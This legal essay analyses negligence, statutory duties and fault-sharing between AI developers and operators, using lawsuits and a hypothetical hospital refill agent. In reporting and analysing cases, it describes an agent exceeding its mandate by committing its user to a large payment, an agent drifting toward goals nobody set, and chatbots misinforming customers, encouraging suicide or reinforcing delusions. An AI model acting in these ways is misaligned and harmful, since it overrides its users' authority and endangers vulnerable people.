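American law requires people to take care in what they do themselves, but it does not generally require them to rescue strangers, even when they know of the danger. The Raines say that ChatGPT's own replies made their son's condition worse, so their complaint is about OpenAI's own conduct. On that view, OpenAI owed him reasonable care before any software flagged a message. The flags would be evidence that it breached this duty, because they would show that the company had the means to recognise the danger and continued anyway.

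The lawsuits over a school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, raise a harder question, because the victims were not users. In February 2026, a woman killed eight people there and then herself. Her victims' lawyers, Edelson PC (2026), allege that OpenAI's monitoring flagged her account in June 2025 for planning gun violence. According to the lawyers, a safety team judged the threat credible and urged the company to tell the police, but leaders overruled the team and only closed the account. The lawyers say she then opened another. OpenAI has acknowledged that it did not alert the police, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, has apologised.

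The best-known exception to the rule about strangers comes from *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976). A patient told his psychotherapist that he intended to kill a young woman, and later killed her. California's highest court held that a therapist who has reason to believe that a patient poses a serious danger must take reasonable steps to protect the intended victim. The court based this duty on the special relationship between therapist and patient.

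OpenAI denied having that kind of duty in a filing of 7 December 2026 that asked the court to dismiss the suits, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026), which draws on TechCrunch's coverage. Unlike a chatbot company, a therapist examines a small number of patients and is professionally trained to assess them. This difference matters less if the safety team did identify a credible threat, because trained people would then have assessed one particular user. OpenAI also told the court that ChatGPT had refused the shooter's prompts more than 1,800 times. This helps show that the safeguards often worked, but it may also help the victims show that the company had ample warning.

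Courts can order a company to stop without settling this question. In April 2026, a California judge ordered OpenAI to keep an alleged stalker's account suspended until a further hearing, according to Bloomberg Law's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026). Edelson PC, which represents the woman he allegedly harassed, says that OpenAI's software had flagged him earlier and that a human reviewer had restored his account.

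A duty to act on every alert would be unworkable. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. With 800 million weekly users, that was about 1.2 million people a week. Reviewing each case for five minutes would take about 2,500 full-time staff. Calling the police about every case would expose private conversations and put some people in greater danger. Suddenly ending a conversation can harm someone in crisis who has nobody else to talk to, so this kind of stop also needs a fallback, such as a direct connection to a trained person.

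Reasonable care can require stronger action as the evidence gets stronger. One uncertain flag might justify only a change in how the chatbot replies. Dozens of high-confidence flags on a child's account could justify human review, and a specific, credible threat found in that review could justify calling the police. Human review costs much less if the company limits it to the accounts with the most serious patterns.

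A company could not safely avoid this duty by scanning nothing, nor could a hospital by leaving its log unread. Knight was not excused merely because nobody had designed its 97 emails as alerts. The duty is easier to establish for the hospital, because it already owes its patients reasonable care. When its software counts 165 changed prescriptions in four hours, the remaining question is how long a careful hospital would have let the agent keep running.

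## Operators who did not build the system: their duties and their share of fault

A hospital can be careless with an AI agent that handles prescription refills, even if it did not build the agent and cannot explain how it works. The hospital chose the agent, connected it to patient records and decided who would monitor it. The developer made none of these decisions and knows less about the patients, although it knows far more about the software. If a refill poisons a patient, the law has to divide responsibility between the hospital and the developer.

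### What each party can know

The developer knows how it trained the agent, how the tests went and what has gone wrong at every customer, while the hospital knows where its records come from, how many pharmacists work at night and what happened yesterday. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *A Conceptual Model to Guide AI Risk Governance Strategies* points out that people outside the companies that build AI models often have the expertise needed to prevent harm.

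The agent described earlier misread one in 100 imported records. Those records made up 1% of the hospital's requests, and the misreadings led to 100 dangerous errors a month. Suppose the hospital merges with a group of rural clinics, and imported records rise to 10% of its requests. It can expect 1,000 dangerous errors a month. The agent has not changed, and nothing in the developer's test results indicates the increase, but the hospital's managers had known about the merger for a year.

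The developer is better placed than the operator to recognize rare errors. A hospital that notices one order for daily methotrexate may take it for a fluke, while a developer that hears from 50 hospitals may learn of 50 such orders.

Hand's formula helps divide precautions between developers and operators, because the burden of a precaution depends on who takes it. Software that flags ambiguous abbreviations might cost $50,000 to write. That is $1,000 per hospital if the developer writes it once for 50 customers, but $50,000 per hospital if each commissions its own. The hospital can report the merger in one email, whereas the developer would have to keep asking all its customers to find out about it.

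The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, also wants policymakers to assign distinct responsibilities to the appropriate company in each supply chain. It warns that small businesses dealing directly with customers may lack the power, access or capability to address every risk.

### What a careful operator does

American courts already expect hospitals to choose and supervise the people and equipment that treat patients. In *Thompson v. Nason Hospital* (1991), Pennsylvania's highest court held that a hospital must take reasonable care to maintain safe equipment, select competent doctors, oversee the care they give and enforce adequate rules. The patient must also show that the hospital knew, or should have known, about the defect or procedure that caused the harm. A refill agent is equipment that does part of a pharmacist's job, so a court could extend these duties to it with little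 difficulty.

To choose a suitable system, the hospital should ask about the price and the average error rate, but also how often the agent fails on each kind of record it will receive and what has gone wrong where others have used it. If the developer tested the agent only on adults' records, a children's hospital should choose a different system.

Local testing can be cheap if the hospital tests the cases that make it unusual. After the merger, pharmacists could check the agent's decisions on 300 imported records for $1,800, with about a 95% chance of finding at least one error. At the earlier average of $5,000 per error, the 900 extra errors a month cause about $4.5 million of harm a month. A hospital would struggle to defend skipping this test.

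The hospital also has to use the agent as the developer instructs unless it has a good reason not to. A hospital that feeds the agent imported records against the manual's advice takes on a risk the developer warned it about. But following the manual is not always enough. If pharmacists have already corrected 11 wrong methotrexate orders, a careful hospital acts on that knowledge even if the manual does not mention the drug.

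Staff need training on the agent's particular mistakes. A pharmacist would learn more from twenty of its real errors, including the misread "M", than from a lecture on how language models work. Article 4 of the EU AI Act, as rewritten in 2026, requires providers and deployers to take measures to support their staff's AI literacy, whether or not the system is high-risk. They do not have to guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level.

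Monitoring and suspending the agent protect the hospital's own patients. Telling the developer about an error also protects patients at the other 49 hospitals. The hospital probably owes those patients no duty in American negligence law because it has no relationship with them. Legislation that requires operators to report what they find therefore creates a duty that negligence law probably does not.

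### Articles 26 and 27 of the AI Act

Article 26 turns several of these precautions into duties for deployers of high-risk systems. Besides the rules on instructions, oversight, logs and suspension, the text in Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers* requires a deployer to:

- ensure that input data are relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's purpose, to the extent that it controls them;
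- inform workers' representatives and the affected workers before it subjects workers to a high-risk system;
- cooperate with the authorities.

Under the rule on input data, the hospital in the methotrexate case would have to consider whether a record with an unexplained "M" is suitable input, because the hospital decides which records reach the agent. The words "to the extent" limit this duty to data the hospital controls, which excludes data that the developer's software collects by itself.

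A deployer must also tell people when a system helps make decisions about them, but only if the system is covered by Annex III, the Act's list of high-risk uses such as recruitment and credit scoring. If the refill agent is high-risk, that is probably because it is a medical device. In that case, Article 26 would not require the hospital to tell the methotrexate patient that software had approved her refill, though data protection law might. This gap is odd, since a patient who knew might read the label more carefully.

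According to the European Commission's page on the article, a deployer's duties to follow instructions and assign oversight do not replace its other obligations under EU and national law. A hospital could therefore follow the instructions and still be negligent under German law, for example.

Article 27 requires some deployers to assess a system's effects on fundamental rights before they first use it. This duty covers public bodies, private organisations that provide public services, and companies that use AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance. The assessment must describe how and how often the deployer will use the system, which groups it may harm, how people will oversee it, and what the deployer will do if harm occurs, including how it will handle complaints. The deployer must send the results to the supervisory authority and update the assessment when the facts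 change. Since the 2026 amendments, the deployer may refer to its data protection assessment instead of repeating it.

The article applies only to Annex III uses other than critical infrastructure, so it probably would not cover the refill agent. It would cover a public hospital that used AI to rank emergency patients. An assessment would be useful even where the law does not require one, because the merger would have prompted an update, and somebody would have had to ask what the rural clinics' records looked like.

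### When an operator becomes the provider

An operator that changes a system enough takes on the developer's duties as well. Article 25 sets out when this happens.

| What the hospital does | Its position under Article 25 |
|---|---|
| Puts its own name on the refill agent | Provider, though its contract with the developer can allocate the work differently |
| Retrains the agent on its own patients' records | Provider, if this is a substantial modification |
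| Uses an ordinary chatbot to rank emergency patients | Provider, because the new purpose makes the chatbot high-risk |
| Lowers the methotrexate limit with a setting that the developer supplied | Deployer |

Retraining is the hardest case. Changes the developer planned for at the original assessment do not count as substantial, so a developer that wants hospitals to adapt the agent can plan and test a range of adaptations in advance. A hospital that goes outside that range would need its own risk management, technical documentation and conformity assessment. Few hospitals could manage this, so most would do better to ask the developer to make the change.

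When an operator becomes the provider of a system, the original provider loses that status for that system but must cooperate with the new one. Under the 2026 amendments, this cooperation can include providing documentation, information about known limitations and failure modes, and access for testing. This duty does not apply if the original provider has clearly specified that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one.

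A chatbot company can therefore put one sentence in its terms and owe the hospital nothing under this article. If the hospital uses the chatbot to rank emergency patients anyway, it takes on a provider's duties without the test results it needs to fulfil them. This is fair to the chatbot company, which never tested for that use, but it requires more proof from the hospital, which has less information.

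The refill agent's developer has its own suppliers, and Article 25 requires a written agreement between the provider of a high-risk system and any company that supplies an AI model or component for it. The agreement must cover the information and technical access the provider needs. Some free and open-source components are exempt, but this exemption doesn't extend to general-purpose models. These rules allocate duties only under the Act, so a developer that ceases to be the provider may still owe patients reasonable care in negligence.

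### Moffatt v. Air Canada

The best-known ruling against an operator was against Air Canada, over what its website's chatbot told a customer about a discount. Jake Moffatt was looking for flights after his grandmother died in November 2022. The chatbot told him he could buy a ticket immediately and apply for the reduced bereavement fare within 90 days. Its reply linked to a page with the correct rule, which did not allow him to claim the discount after travelling. He bought the tickets, and Air Canada refused the refund.

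In February 2024, British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims, found Air Canada liable for negligent misrepresentation. The tribunal understood the airline to be suggesting that its chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. It called this "a remarkable submission" and held that the airline was responsible for everything on its website, whether on a static page or from a chatbot. It found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and that the customer, Moffatt, had no reason to check one part of the site against another. Moffatt won C$812.02, including interest and fees.

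The decision binds no other court, and it does not settle how much care would have been enough. Air Canada did not tell the tribunal what kind of chatbot it used or how anyone had tested it. An airline that checked a sample of answers every week might have a better defence. The chatbot company in Hangzhou won partly because it showed what precautions it had taken, and partly because its user had lost nothing.

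Air Canada was also unusually well placed to prevent the error because it wrote the fare rules. Its staff could have asked the chatbot 50 questions about bereavement fares and checked the answers in an afternoon, while the supplier of a general chatbot would not have known the right answers.

Nobody in *Moffatt* argued about whether a supplier should share the blame. Wills's *Care for Chatbots* examines that problem in Canadian and English negligence law. One difficulty is deciding who makes a statement when a language model generates it, so Wills asks who controls the system. The answer is easy for the chatbot's statement about the bereavement fare, because the airline offered the chatbot to its own customers under its own name.

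### Mobley v. Workday

In 2023, Derek Mobley sued Workday, a supplier of recruitment software, in federal court in California, alleging discrimination by race, age and disability. He did not sue the operators, which were the companies that used the software to hire. Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, had applied for more than 100 jobs at these companies, and all of them rejected him. He alleges that one rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied.

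Workday replied that it was not the employer. But the federal discrimination statutes also cover an employer's agents, meaning people or companies that act on the employer's behalf. In July 2024, Judge Rita Lin let the case continue on that basis. According to Akin Gump's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* (2026), she found it plausible that Workday's customers had delegated to it their traditional function of rejecting and advancing candidates. She rejected the argument that Workday was an "employment agency", because nothing suggested that it recruited people for employers.

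In May 2025 the judge allowed the age claim to proceed as a collective action, which other applicants can join. Workday objected that its tools affected applicants differently from one employer to the next. According to Law and the Workplace's *AI Bias Lawsuit Against Workday Reaches Next Stage* (2025), she answered that Mobley had alleged a single policy, the use of Workday's recommendation system to score, sort, rank or screen applicants. The ruling was preliminary, and Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* notes that Workday can present evidence on the point after the parties exchange documents.

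Workday tried again in January 2026, arguing, according to HR Dive, that the federal age discrimination law does not protect job applicants from "disparate impact", where a practice that looks neutral harms one group more than others. Two federal appeals courts elsewhere had taken that view. Bussing concluded in *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday* that the judge's order of 6 March changed little.

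On 22 June 2026, the judge rejected most of Workday's objections to the amended claims. *The Workday AI litigation moves forward* (Fellows, 2026) reports that California's discrimination laws may protect applicants in other states if the conduct originated in Workday's California operations. The judge also allowed disability claims based on indirect signs, such as gaps in employment that might reflect an illness. By July, no court had decided whether the software discriminated, and Fellows describes the case as far from a final decision.

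*Mobley* is not a negligence case, and a disparate-impact claim does not require proof of carelessness. A patient could not simply sue the refill agent's developer as the hospital's "agent" under the same statutes, but the reasoning about delegation is still useful to her. A developer whose software approves or rejects people's requests will find it hard to present itself as the maker of a passive tool. Applicants can also sue the employers, who made the final hiring decisions.

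### What happened to Colorado's split duties

Colorado tried to divide duties between developers and deployers by statute. Its 2024 AI law, SB 24-205, would have required both to use reasonable care to protect people from known or reasonably foreseeable risks of algorithmic discrimination in decisions about matters such as jobs, loans and healthcare. Developers would have had to tell deployers about training data, tests and limitations, and deployers would have had to run a risk management programme and assess their systems every year. A company that met these requirements would have been presumed to have taken reasonable care.

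Neither duty took effect. Colorado's legislature postponed the law from February to June 2026, and in May 2026 replaced it with SB 26-189, which takes effect on 1 January 2027. The new law drops the duties of reasonable care. It instead requires developers to supply documentation, and deployers to tell people about automated decisions, explain unfavourable ones and offer human review. As of December 2026, people harmed by such systems in Colorado still depend on older law.

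The repeal removed a useful list of what each party should do, but it makes no difference to the methotrexate patient, because the 2024 law concerned discrimination and the agent would have misread the "M" whatever her age or race.

### Comparative fault and contribution

If both the developer and the hospital were careless, American jurors usually give each a percentage of the fault, and each should end up bearing that percentage of the loss. In 2025, for example, a Florida jury attributed a third of the fault for a fatal crash to Tesla and the rest to the driver.

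A separate rule determines how much the patient can collect from each defendant. Under joint and several liability, she can collect the full amount from either one. A defendant that pays more than its share can then claim the excess from the other, which lawyers call contribution. Under several liability, each defendant owes her only its own share. Many states mix the two. In California, for example, defendants are jointly liable for economic losses such as medical bills but only severally liable for pain and suffering.

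The patient may also be partly at fault. Three other patients noticed that the label was wrong, and jurors might think that someone who had taken the drug weekly for years should have noticed too. If they assign her 10% of the fault, most states would reduce her compensation by 10%. In four states and the District of Columbia, she would normally get no compensation if she was careless at all.

Yao points to California's AB 316, which prevents a defendant that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing, as a standalone defence, that the system acted autonomously. The defendant can still argue that another party was more at fault.

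### One poisoning under two sets of facts

Suppose the methotrexate patient's losses total $600,000, and she did nothing careless. The agent misread the same "M" in both columns below. The percentages are only plausible guesses, since jurors have no formula for dividing fault. Under the Restatement, they should consider how each party's conduct created the risk, including how much that party knew about the risk, and how strongly the conduct contributed to the harm.

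| | A developer that kept quiet | A hospital that removed a safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Knew from its tests that the agent misread abbreviations in imported records, but did not tell hospitals. Offered a limit only in days | Warned hospitals about the abbreviations. Blocked imported records and set a limit of 100 mg by default |
| Hospital | Tested the agent on too few imported records to find the fault | Unblocked imported records and raised the limit to 1,000 mg to save pharmacists' time |
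| Division of fault | Developer 85%, hospital 15% | Developer 10%, hospital 90% |
| Shares of the loss | $510,000 and $90,000 | $60,000 and $540,000 |

In the first case, the hospital could have found the fault with a better test, but the developer had already found it and only had to send a message. In the second, the hospital knew the danger and accepted it. The developer keeps a small share because its software let a customer raise a lethal drug's limit tenfold without a second confirmation, though other jurors might reasonably give it none.

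In the second case, the developer's warning could also help its own defence. Yao compares professional AI systems with prescription drugs, where an adequate warning to the doctor can discharge the manufacturer's duty to warn the patient. A developer that told the hospital's pharmacists about the abbreviations could similarly argue that it had warned the people best able to act. It could not argue this in the first case, because it told nobody.

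Suppose the developer in the first case has gone bankrupt. Under joint and several liability, the hospital pays the full $600,000 and has a worthless claim against the developer for $510,000. Under several liability, the patient receives $90,000. Under California's rule, if half her loss is economic, she receives $345,000, which is all $300,000 of her economic loss plus 15% of the other $300,000. An operator choosing a developer should therefore ask about its finances and insurance as well as its system's error rate.

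A patient may not know what the developer and the hospital each did. Mozilla (2025) proposes that companies along the AI supply chain share liability where a claimant can show fault, and that claimants get a lighter burden of proof and better access to evidence. Under the EU's new Product Liability Directive, which goes further, the developer of a defective agent owes the patient full compensation even if the hospital's mistake contributed, and must then seek the hospital's share from the hospital.

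### Contracts that move the loss

Companies can agree in advance to divide a loss differently from how a jury would. An indemnity is a promise to cover another party's liability. Suppose the hospital, in the case where the developer kept quiet, had agreed to indemnify the developer against all claims arising from the agent's output. The patient collects $510,000 from the developer, and the developer demands it back from the hospital, which then bears the whole loss despite having 15% of the fault. Many American courts will enforce such a clause for the developer's own negligence only if the wording clearly covers it.

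Developers also cap what they owe their customers. OpenAI's consumer terms of December 2024, for example, limited its liability to the greater of $100 and the fees the customer had paid over the previous 12 months. Under a similar clause, a hospital that paid $120,000 a year in fees and had a $510,000 claim against the developer could recover at most $120,000.

Neither clause binds the patient, because she did not sign anything. She can still sue the developer for her full loss, at least where the state allows joint liability. A notice in the hospital's own paperwork would not help much either, because American courts often refuse to enforce waivers of liability for negligence in medical care.

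Sometimes the person who signed the contract is also the one who loses money. Yao retells a *New York Times* report about Sebastian Heyneman, who asked an AI agent to arrange a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent agreed to pay 24,000 Swiss francs for a corporate sponsorship. He could not pay that much, the organisers threatened to bar him, and he eventually paid nearly €4,000 to attend.

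Yao argues that a general request to arrange meetings should not authorise a five-figure payment. If the agent had no spending cap or confirmation step, the loss might fall on the developer, the company that supplied the tool or the deployer. A user who knowingly gave the agent unlimited authority to pay would share the fault. A contract that makes the customer liable for everything the agent does would override this analysis.

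Such a contract is defensible when the customer can control the risk. A customer who declines a €500 spending cap for convenience has made a real choice. But if the developer offers no cap, the clause puts the loss on a customer who could not have prevented it and gives the developer less reason to build one in. Hospitals usually have more bargaining power than Heyneman. Fellows advises employers to review the indemnities, audit rights and promises about bias testing in their AI contracts, and a hospital could likewise demand dosing tests. The test results may be worth more to the hospital than the indemnity, because they can prevent the injury.

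### Two accounts of where the fault lies

How jurors divide fault depends on what they think went wrong. Fraser and Suzor (2025), in *Locating fault for AI harms*, treat a hazard as a set of social and technical conditions, including what the system lets people do, where they use it and how their organisation works. They argue against starting from a single wrong output with a single technical cause. Jurors who start there, with the moment when the agent read "M" as "morning", will look mainly at the developer.

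The idea comes from system safety, a field in which engineers have studied accidents in partly automated systems for decades. *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (2022) explains the field's central assumption that choices about the model alone cannot make an AI system safe. Engineers also have to analyse the setting, the people affected and the institutions around the system. For the methotrexate patient, the analysis might begin like this.

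| Condition | Who could have changed it |
|---|---|
| The other clinic wrote "M" without explaining it | The clinic, or the hospital when it imported the record |
| The agent guessed what "M" meant | The developer |
| The limit counted days, not milligrams | The developer, by offering a better setting, or the hospital, by adding its own |
| Nobody searched the log for daily orders | The hospital |

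If any one of these conditions had been different, the patient would probably not have been harmed. No one needed to foresee a rounding error on a busy server to change them. According to *Locating fault for AI harms*, this approach clarifies what each company in the chain can reasonably foresee and what kinds of care it can take.

Fraser's *Using existing legal frameworks to ensure AI accountability* applies the same reasoning to companion chatbots. Nobody can predict each message, but people chose to market some of these products to users with mental illness, make them available to children and offer personas such as a "possessive girlfriend". Dependency and emotional abuse were foreseeable results of those choices.

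Yao judges fault more narrowly, by the relationship between a person's plan and what the agent did. In "pure tool" use, the person controls every step, and ordinary product law applies. In joint planning, one side sets the goal and the other works out the means, or an AI system gives advice that a person carries out. In "autonomous drift", the agent pursues a goal nobody gave it, and Yao would make the developer strictly liable for a defective design. The audit log shows which description fits the harmful step.

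The methotrexate order was joint planning, because the hospital set the goal of refilling prescriptions and the agent chose the dose schedule. Yao compares this to hiring an independent contractor. A client who specifies only the result is generally not liable for the contractor's careless methods, so responsibility should shift towards whoever gave the agent dangerous powers without limits.

This comparison works better for Heyneman than for the hospital. Even a client who hires an independent contractor must choose a competent one, and a hospital cannot delegate some of its duties to patients. Yao also often groups "the developer or deployer" together as the side that built or configured the agent. That separates them from an individual user but does not divide the loss between the two companies the patient is suing.

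The table of conditions is more useful for that division. It includes decisions that never appear in the agent's log, such as making a purchase based on price or staffing a night shift with one pharmacist. But it doesn't rank the contributors it lists, and an investigator can always add another row after an accident. Jurors still have to ask who knew about each condition and how easily that party could have changed it.

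### Errors that users cannot catch

In *Negligence and AI's Human Users* (2020), Andrew Selbst doubts that negligence law can do much about people who rely on AI. He points out that the law requires people to notice danger and respond to it. A decision tool is valuable because it finds patterns that its users cannot, so they may be unable to tell its good advice from its bad. If a reasonable doctor would have followed the wrong advice, the doctor was not careless, and the injured patient cannot recover damages from the doctor. Selbst fears that victims will increasingly bear the losses.

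Restrepo and colleagues later added support for his worry, arguing that a long run of correct output can increase the risk of harm because it builds the user's trust just before an error.

The problem is more serious when outputs are harder to check. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), two New York lawyers filed a brief citing six judicial opinions that ChatGPT had invented. Any lawyer can look up a citation in a minute. The judge sanctioned the two lawyers, mainly because they kept defending the opinions after others had questioned them. A radiologist whose software reports a tumour that no human eye can see has no comparable way to check. The pharmacist who reviews refills is somewhere between the two. She can easily recognise a dangerous methotrexate schedule if her screen shows the original "M" and she has time to look.

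Yao would make the user's duty depend on the information the developer provides. A professional who relies on an expert must question advice that is obviously wrong, but can do so only if the expert is open about sources and uncertainty. A developer that presents a guess as an established fact may therefore be liable for negligent misrepresentation. If its interface warns a pharmacist that a record is ambiguous and she clicks past the warning, she is at fault.

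Selbst's argument is about individual users and is weaker when applied to a large hospital. Individual pharmacists may be unable to recognise a particular error, but the hospital can test 300 imported records, count the changed prescriptions and see that something is wrong, and it is careless if it does not.

A small operator sees too few errors to tell when a system has become less safe. A practice with two doctors might use an AI agent for 200 refill decisions a month. If the agent made one dangerous error in 10,000 decisions, the practice would see one about every four years. If an update made the agent ten times worse, the practice would still wait five months on average for the first error, and one error would prove little. But 500 such practices make 100,000 decisions a month. Even if they noticed and reported only one dangerous error in five, the developer would see reports rise from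 about two a month to 20. For operators of this size, reasonable care mostly means reporting each error promptly, and the developer has the duty to spot the pattern.

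## Proving a breach, and who pays when care was taken

The methotrexate patient can prove what happened to her with the pharmacy's label, which has the instruction to take the drug every morning. To win a negligence claim, she also has to prove that the developer or the hospital was careless, and they hold most of the evidence, including the test results, the audit log and the emails about whether to add a dose limit. The wrong order alone does not prove carelessness, since even an agent built by a very careful developer would occasionally make a dangerous error.

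Claimants in American courts can demand relevant documents before trial through discovery, but defendants sometimes resist. According to Law360's *Tesla Faces Case-Ending Sanctions In Fla. Fatal Crash Suit*, the family of a 19-year-old who died in a crash asked a Florida court to impose sanctions that would end the case. They said Tesla had repeatedly refused to hand over records of underbody impact tests.

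Discovery is also expensive. Ramakrishnan expects that people injured by a model's egregious behaviour will usually find enough evidence of carelessness eventually, but he worries about the cost. If the methotrexate patient has a 70% chance of winning $600,000 and must spend $250,000 on lawyers and experts, her claim is worth $170,000, so the developer can offer a low settlement. If her losses were $60,000, she would expect to lose money by suing. Willing experts may be scarce, because many people who understand the most advanced models used to work for the companies that build them, and some probably still own shares.

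### What the car's data showed in Benavides v. Tesla

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Florida with Autopilot, its driver-assistance system, switched on. He bent down to pick up his phone. The car ran a red light and a stop sign at about 62 miles an hour and hit a parked Chevrolet, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and severely injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

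Within minutes of the crash, the car sent Tesla a file of video and sensor data and deleted its own copy. Tesla said for years that it could not find the data. Experts working for the claimants recovered it from a chip in the car's computer. The data indicated that the software had detected the parked vehicle and a pedestrian, but the car gave no warning in time. Tesla's lawyers conceded that the company had handled the data clumsily but denied that it had hidden anything. They blamed McGee, who had overridden the car's automatic speed control by keeping his foot on the accelerator.

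In August 2025, a federal jury in Miami assigned 33% of the fault to Tesla and the rest to McGee. Tesla's share of the compensation was about $43 million, and the jury added $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla alone. Tesla appealed. In July 2026, while the appeal was still pending, the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked the appeal court to set aside the judgment or limit the punitive damages to three times Tesla's share of the compensation, according to 凤凰网's *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡 特斯拉被判赔2.4亿美元！三州总检察长要求撤销判决* (2026), a Chinese news report. The limit would reduce Tesla's total from about $243 million to about $172 million.

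The claimants sued for defective design and inadequate warnings, not negligence, but the data would have been just as useful in a negligence case. Jurors could use it to ask why a car that had detected an obstacle kept going, when otherwise they would have known mainly that a driver was looking for his phone. A log of what the refill agent read and ordered would let jurors ask similar questions about the hospital and the developer.

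### When an accident suggests carelessness

A claimant can sometimes reach a jury with very little evidence of what the defendant did. In *Byrne v Boadle* (1863), a barrel of flour fell from a Liverpool warehouse onto a passer-by. He could not say what the workers had done wrong, but the court let his claim succeed because barrels do not usually fall out of warehouses unless somebody is careless. Lawyers call this reasoning *res ipsa loquitur*, Latin for "the thing speaks for itself".

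The traditional rule also requires the defendant to have had exclusive control of whatever caused the injury. Under the Restatement (Third), the test is instead whether that type of accident ordinarily results from negligence by a class of people that includes the defendant. In most American states, jurors may then infer negligence but do not have to.

Courts limit the doctrine. Law360's *Fla. Panel Nixes Negligence Inference In Motorcycle Crash* reports that a Florida appeal court ordered a new trial for a motorcyclist whose bike tipped over and injured his passenger. The trial judge had wrongly told jurors that they could infer the motorcyclist was negligent unless he proved otherwise.

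The doctrine is hard to apply to a learned system because careful developers' systems make mistakes too. Suppose a fifth of refill agents come from careless developers and make four dangerous errors in every 10,000 decisions, while the rest make one. If all the agents handle the same number of requests, the careless developers' agents make half of the errors, because 0.2 × 4 = 0.8 × 1. An error alone would then show only that carelessness is as likely as not, and the patient has to show that it is more likely than not.

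The odds change for an error that careful developers almost always prevent, such as ordering penicillin for a patient whose record lists an allergy to it. If careless developers' agents make that error 100 times as often, the chance that it came from a careless developer is

(0.2 × 100) / (0.2 × 100 + 0.8 × 1) ≈ 96%

Jurors know from experience that barrels should not fall out of warehouses, but few know how often a good refill agent misreads a record. The patient may have to hire an expert to tell them, which brings back part of the cost the doctrine was supposed to save.

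Control is also difficult to establish, because the developer trained the agent, the hospital connected it to the records, and another clinic wrote the "M". In *Ybarra v. Spangard* (1944), California's highest court let a patient who woke from an operation with an injured shoulder use the inference against everyone who had treated him while he was unconscious, so each had to explain what they had done. A court could treat the developer and the hospital the same way, but *Ybarra* is an unusual decision, and many courts would require evidence against each defendant.

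### Ramakrishnan's malfunction doctrine

Product liability law already has a version of this inference. Many states let jurors infer from a product's clear malfunction that it was defective. Rabb (2026), in *Product-Defect Presumption Lives On*, reports that a Florida appeal court upheld a $103 million award against Ford over a modified Mustang that exploded in 2017.

Ramakrishnan wants courts to create a similar rule in negligence, which he calls the "behavioral malfunction doctrine". A claimant who showed that a model had behaved in a clearly flawed way could take her case to the jury without further evidence of carelessness. The jury could find for her on that basis, but it could also accept the developer's account of its precautions.

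In a stronger version, the developer would have to prove that it took reasonable care. If the evidence is evenly balanced or has disappeared, for example because the developer deleted the model version that made the error, the patient would lose under the first version but win under this one.

Ramakrishnan offers several ways to define a malfunction. A court could ask whether the behaviour would be a crime or an intentional tort (a deliberate civil wrong, such as fraud) if a person did it. It could ask whether the behaviour violated a clear and concrete safety expectation of users or others. Or it could compare the behaviour with what the developer specifically intended for the model, or what a careful developer would have intended. Courts could also leave the term undefined at first, as they did with "defect" in the early years of product liability.

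His main examples are a chatbot that encourages a child to commit suicide and one that confirms a psychotic man's delusion that his mother is plotting to kill him. Such behaviour strongly suggests that the developer either skipped a test that would have revealed the danger or knew about the danger and released the model anyway. But he would not presume fault when a medical chatbot suggests a plausible diagnosis that turns out to be wrong.

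The methotrexate order does not resemble a deliberate wrong, since a pharmacist who made the same mistake would normally be careless at worst. But it would probably qualify under the second definition, because patients can reasonably expect that nobody will turn a well-known weekly drug into a daily one. An order for 15 mg a week when a specialist would have preferred 10 mg probably would not qualify. Many cases will fall in between, and a judge who treated every wrong dose as a malfunction would come much closer to strict liability than Ramakrishnan intends.

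Ramakrishnan acknowledges that claimants who can rely on the malfunction alone have less reason to investigate how the company tested its product than those who must prove carelessness, so the public may learn less. He answers that it is wrong to make a claimant with a good case do extra work for other people's benefit. Claimants still have a reason to investigate, because evidence of serious wrongdoing can increase their damages. The Raines, for example, allege that OpenAI compressed months of planned safety testing into a week. OpenAI says it tested the model thoroughly.

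### Proving that carelessness caused the injury

The malfunction doctrine concerns breach, but the patient must also show that the breach caused her injury. Suppose a careless developer's agent makes four dangerous errors in 10,000 decisions, and a careful developer's agent would have made one. Carelessness accounts for three of the four errors, so it probably caused the one that injured her. If carelessness raised the rate only from 1 to 1.5 errors per 10,000 decisions, it would account for one error in three. She would then lose under the ordinary rule, even if she proved that the developer had skipped an important test.

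Gabriel Weil, a law professor who favours strict liability for advanced AI, thinks this requirement will defeat many good claims, because nobody can trace how a missing test led to a particular output. Ramakrishnan replies that courts often relax the requirement when the carelessness is clear. His examples include *Zuchowicz v. United States* (1998), in which staff at a naval hospital told Patricia Zuchowicz to take twice the maximum recommended dose of a drug. She later died of a rare lung disease, and it was hard to prove that the correct dose would not have caused it too. Judge Guido Calabresi held that if an act is careless because it makes a certain kind of accident more likely, and that accident happens, a court may conclude that the carelessness caused it.

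The methotrexate patient could use this reasoning against a developer that never checked whether its agent confused weekly with daily doses. It would help her less if the developer's only fault was too little testing in general, because that doesn't make any particular accident much more likely than another.

### The case for strict liability

Under negligence law, an injured patient cannot recover damages if the developer and the hospital took reasonable care, even with perfect evidence. In the earlier example, $100,000 of expected harm a month, or about two injured patients, remained with an automatic dose limit in place, and a further check by pharmacists would have cost more than it saved. Those two patients would therefore bear their own losses. Under strict liability, the company would pay them $100,000 a month, or 10 cents for each of the hospital's million refills.

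In *Machines Without Principals* (2014), which is mainly about self-driving cars, the law professor David Vladeck argued for strict liability for accidents that nobody can explain or trace to anyone's fault. The injured people did nothing wrong, he wrote, while manufacturers can absorb the cost or spread it through their prices. Strict liability also avoids an expensive search for fault that may not exist, and a predictable rule might encourage innovation more than an unpredictable one.

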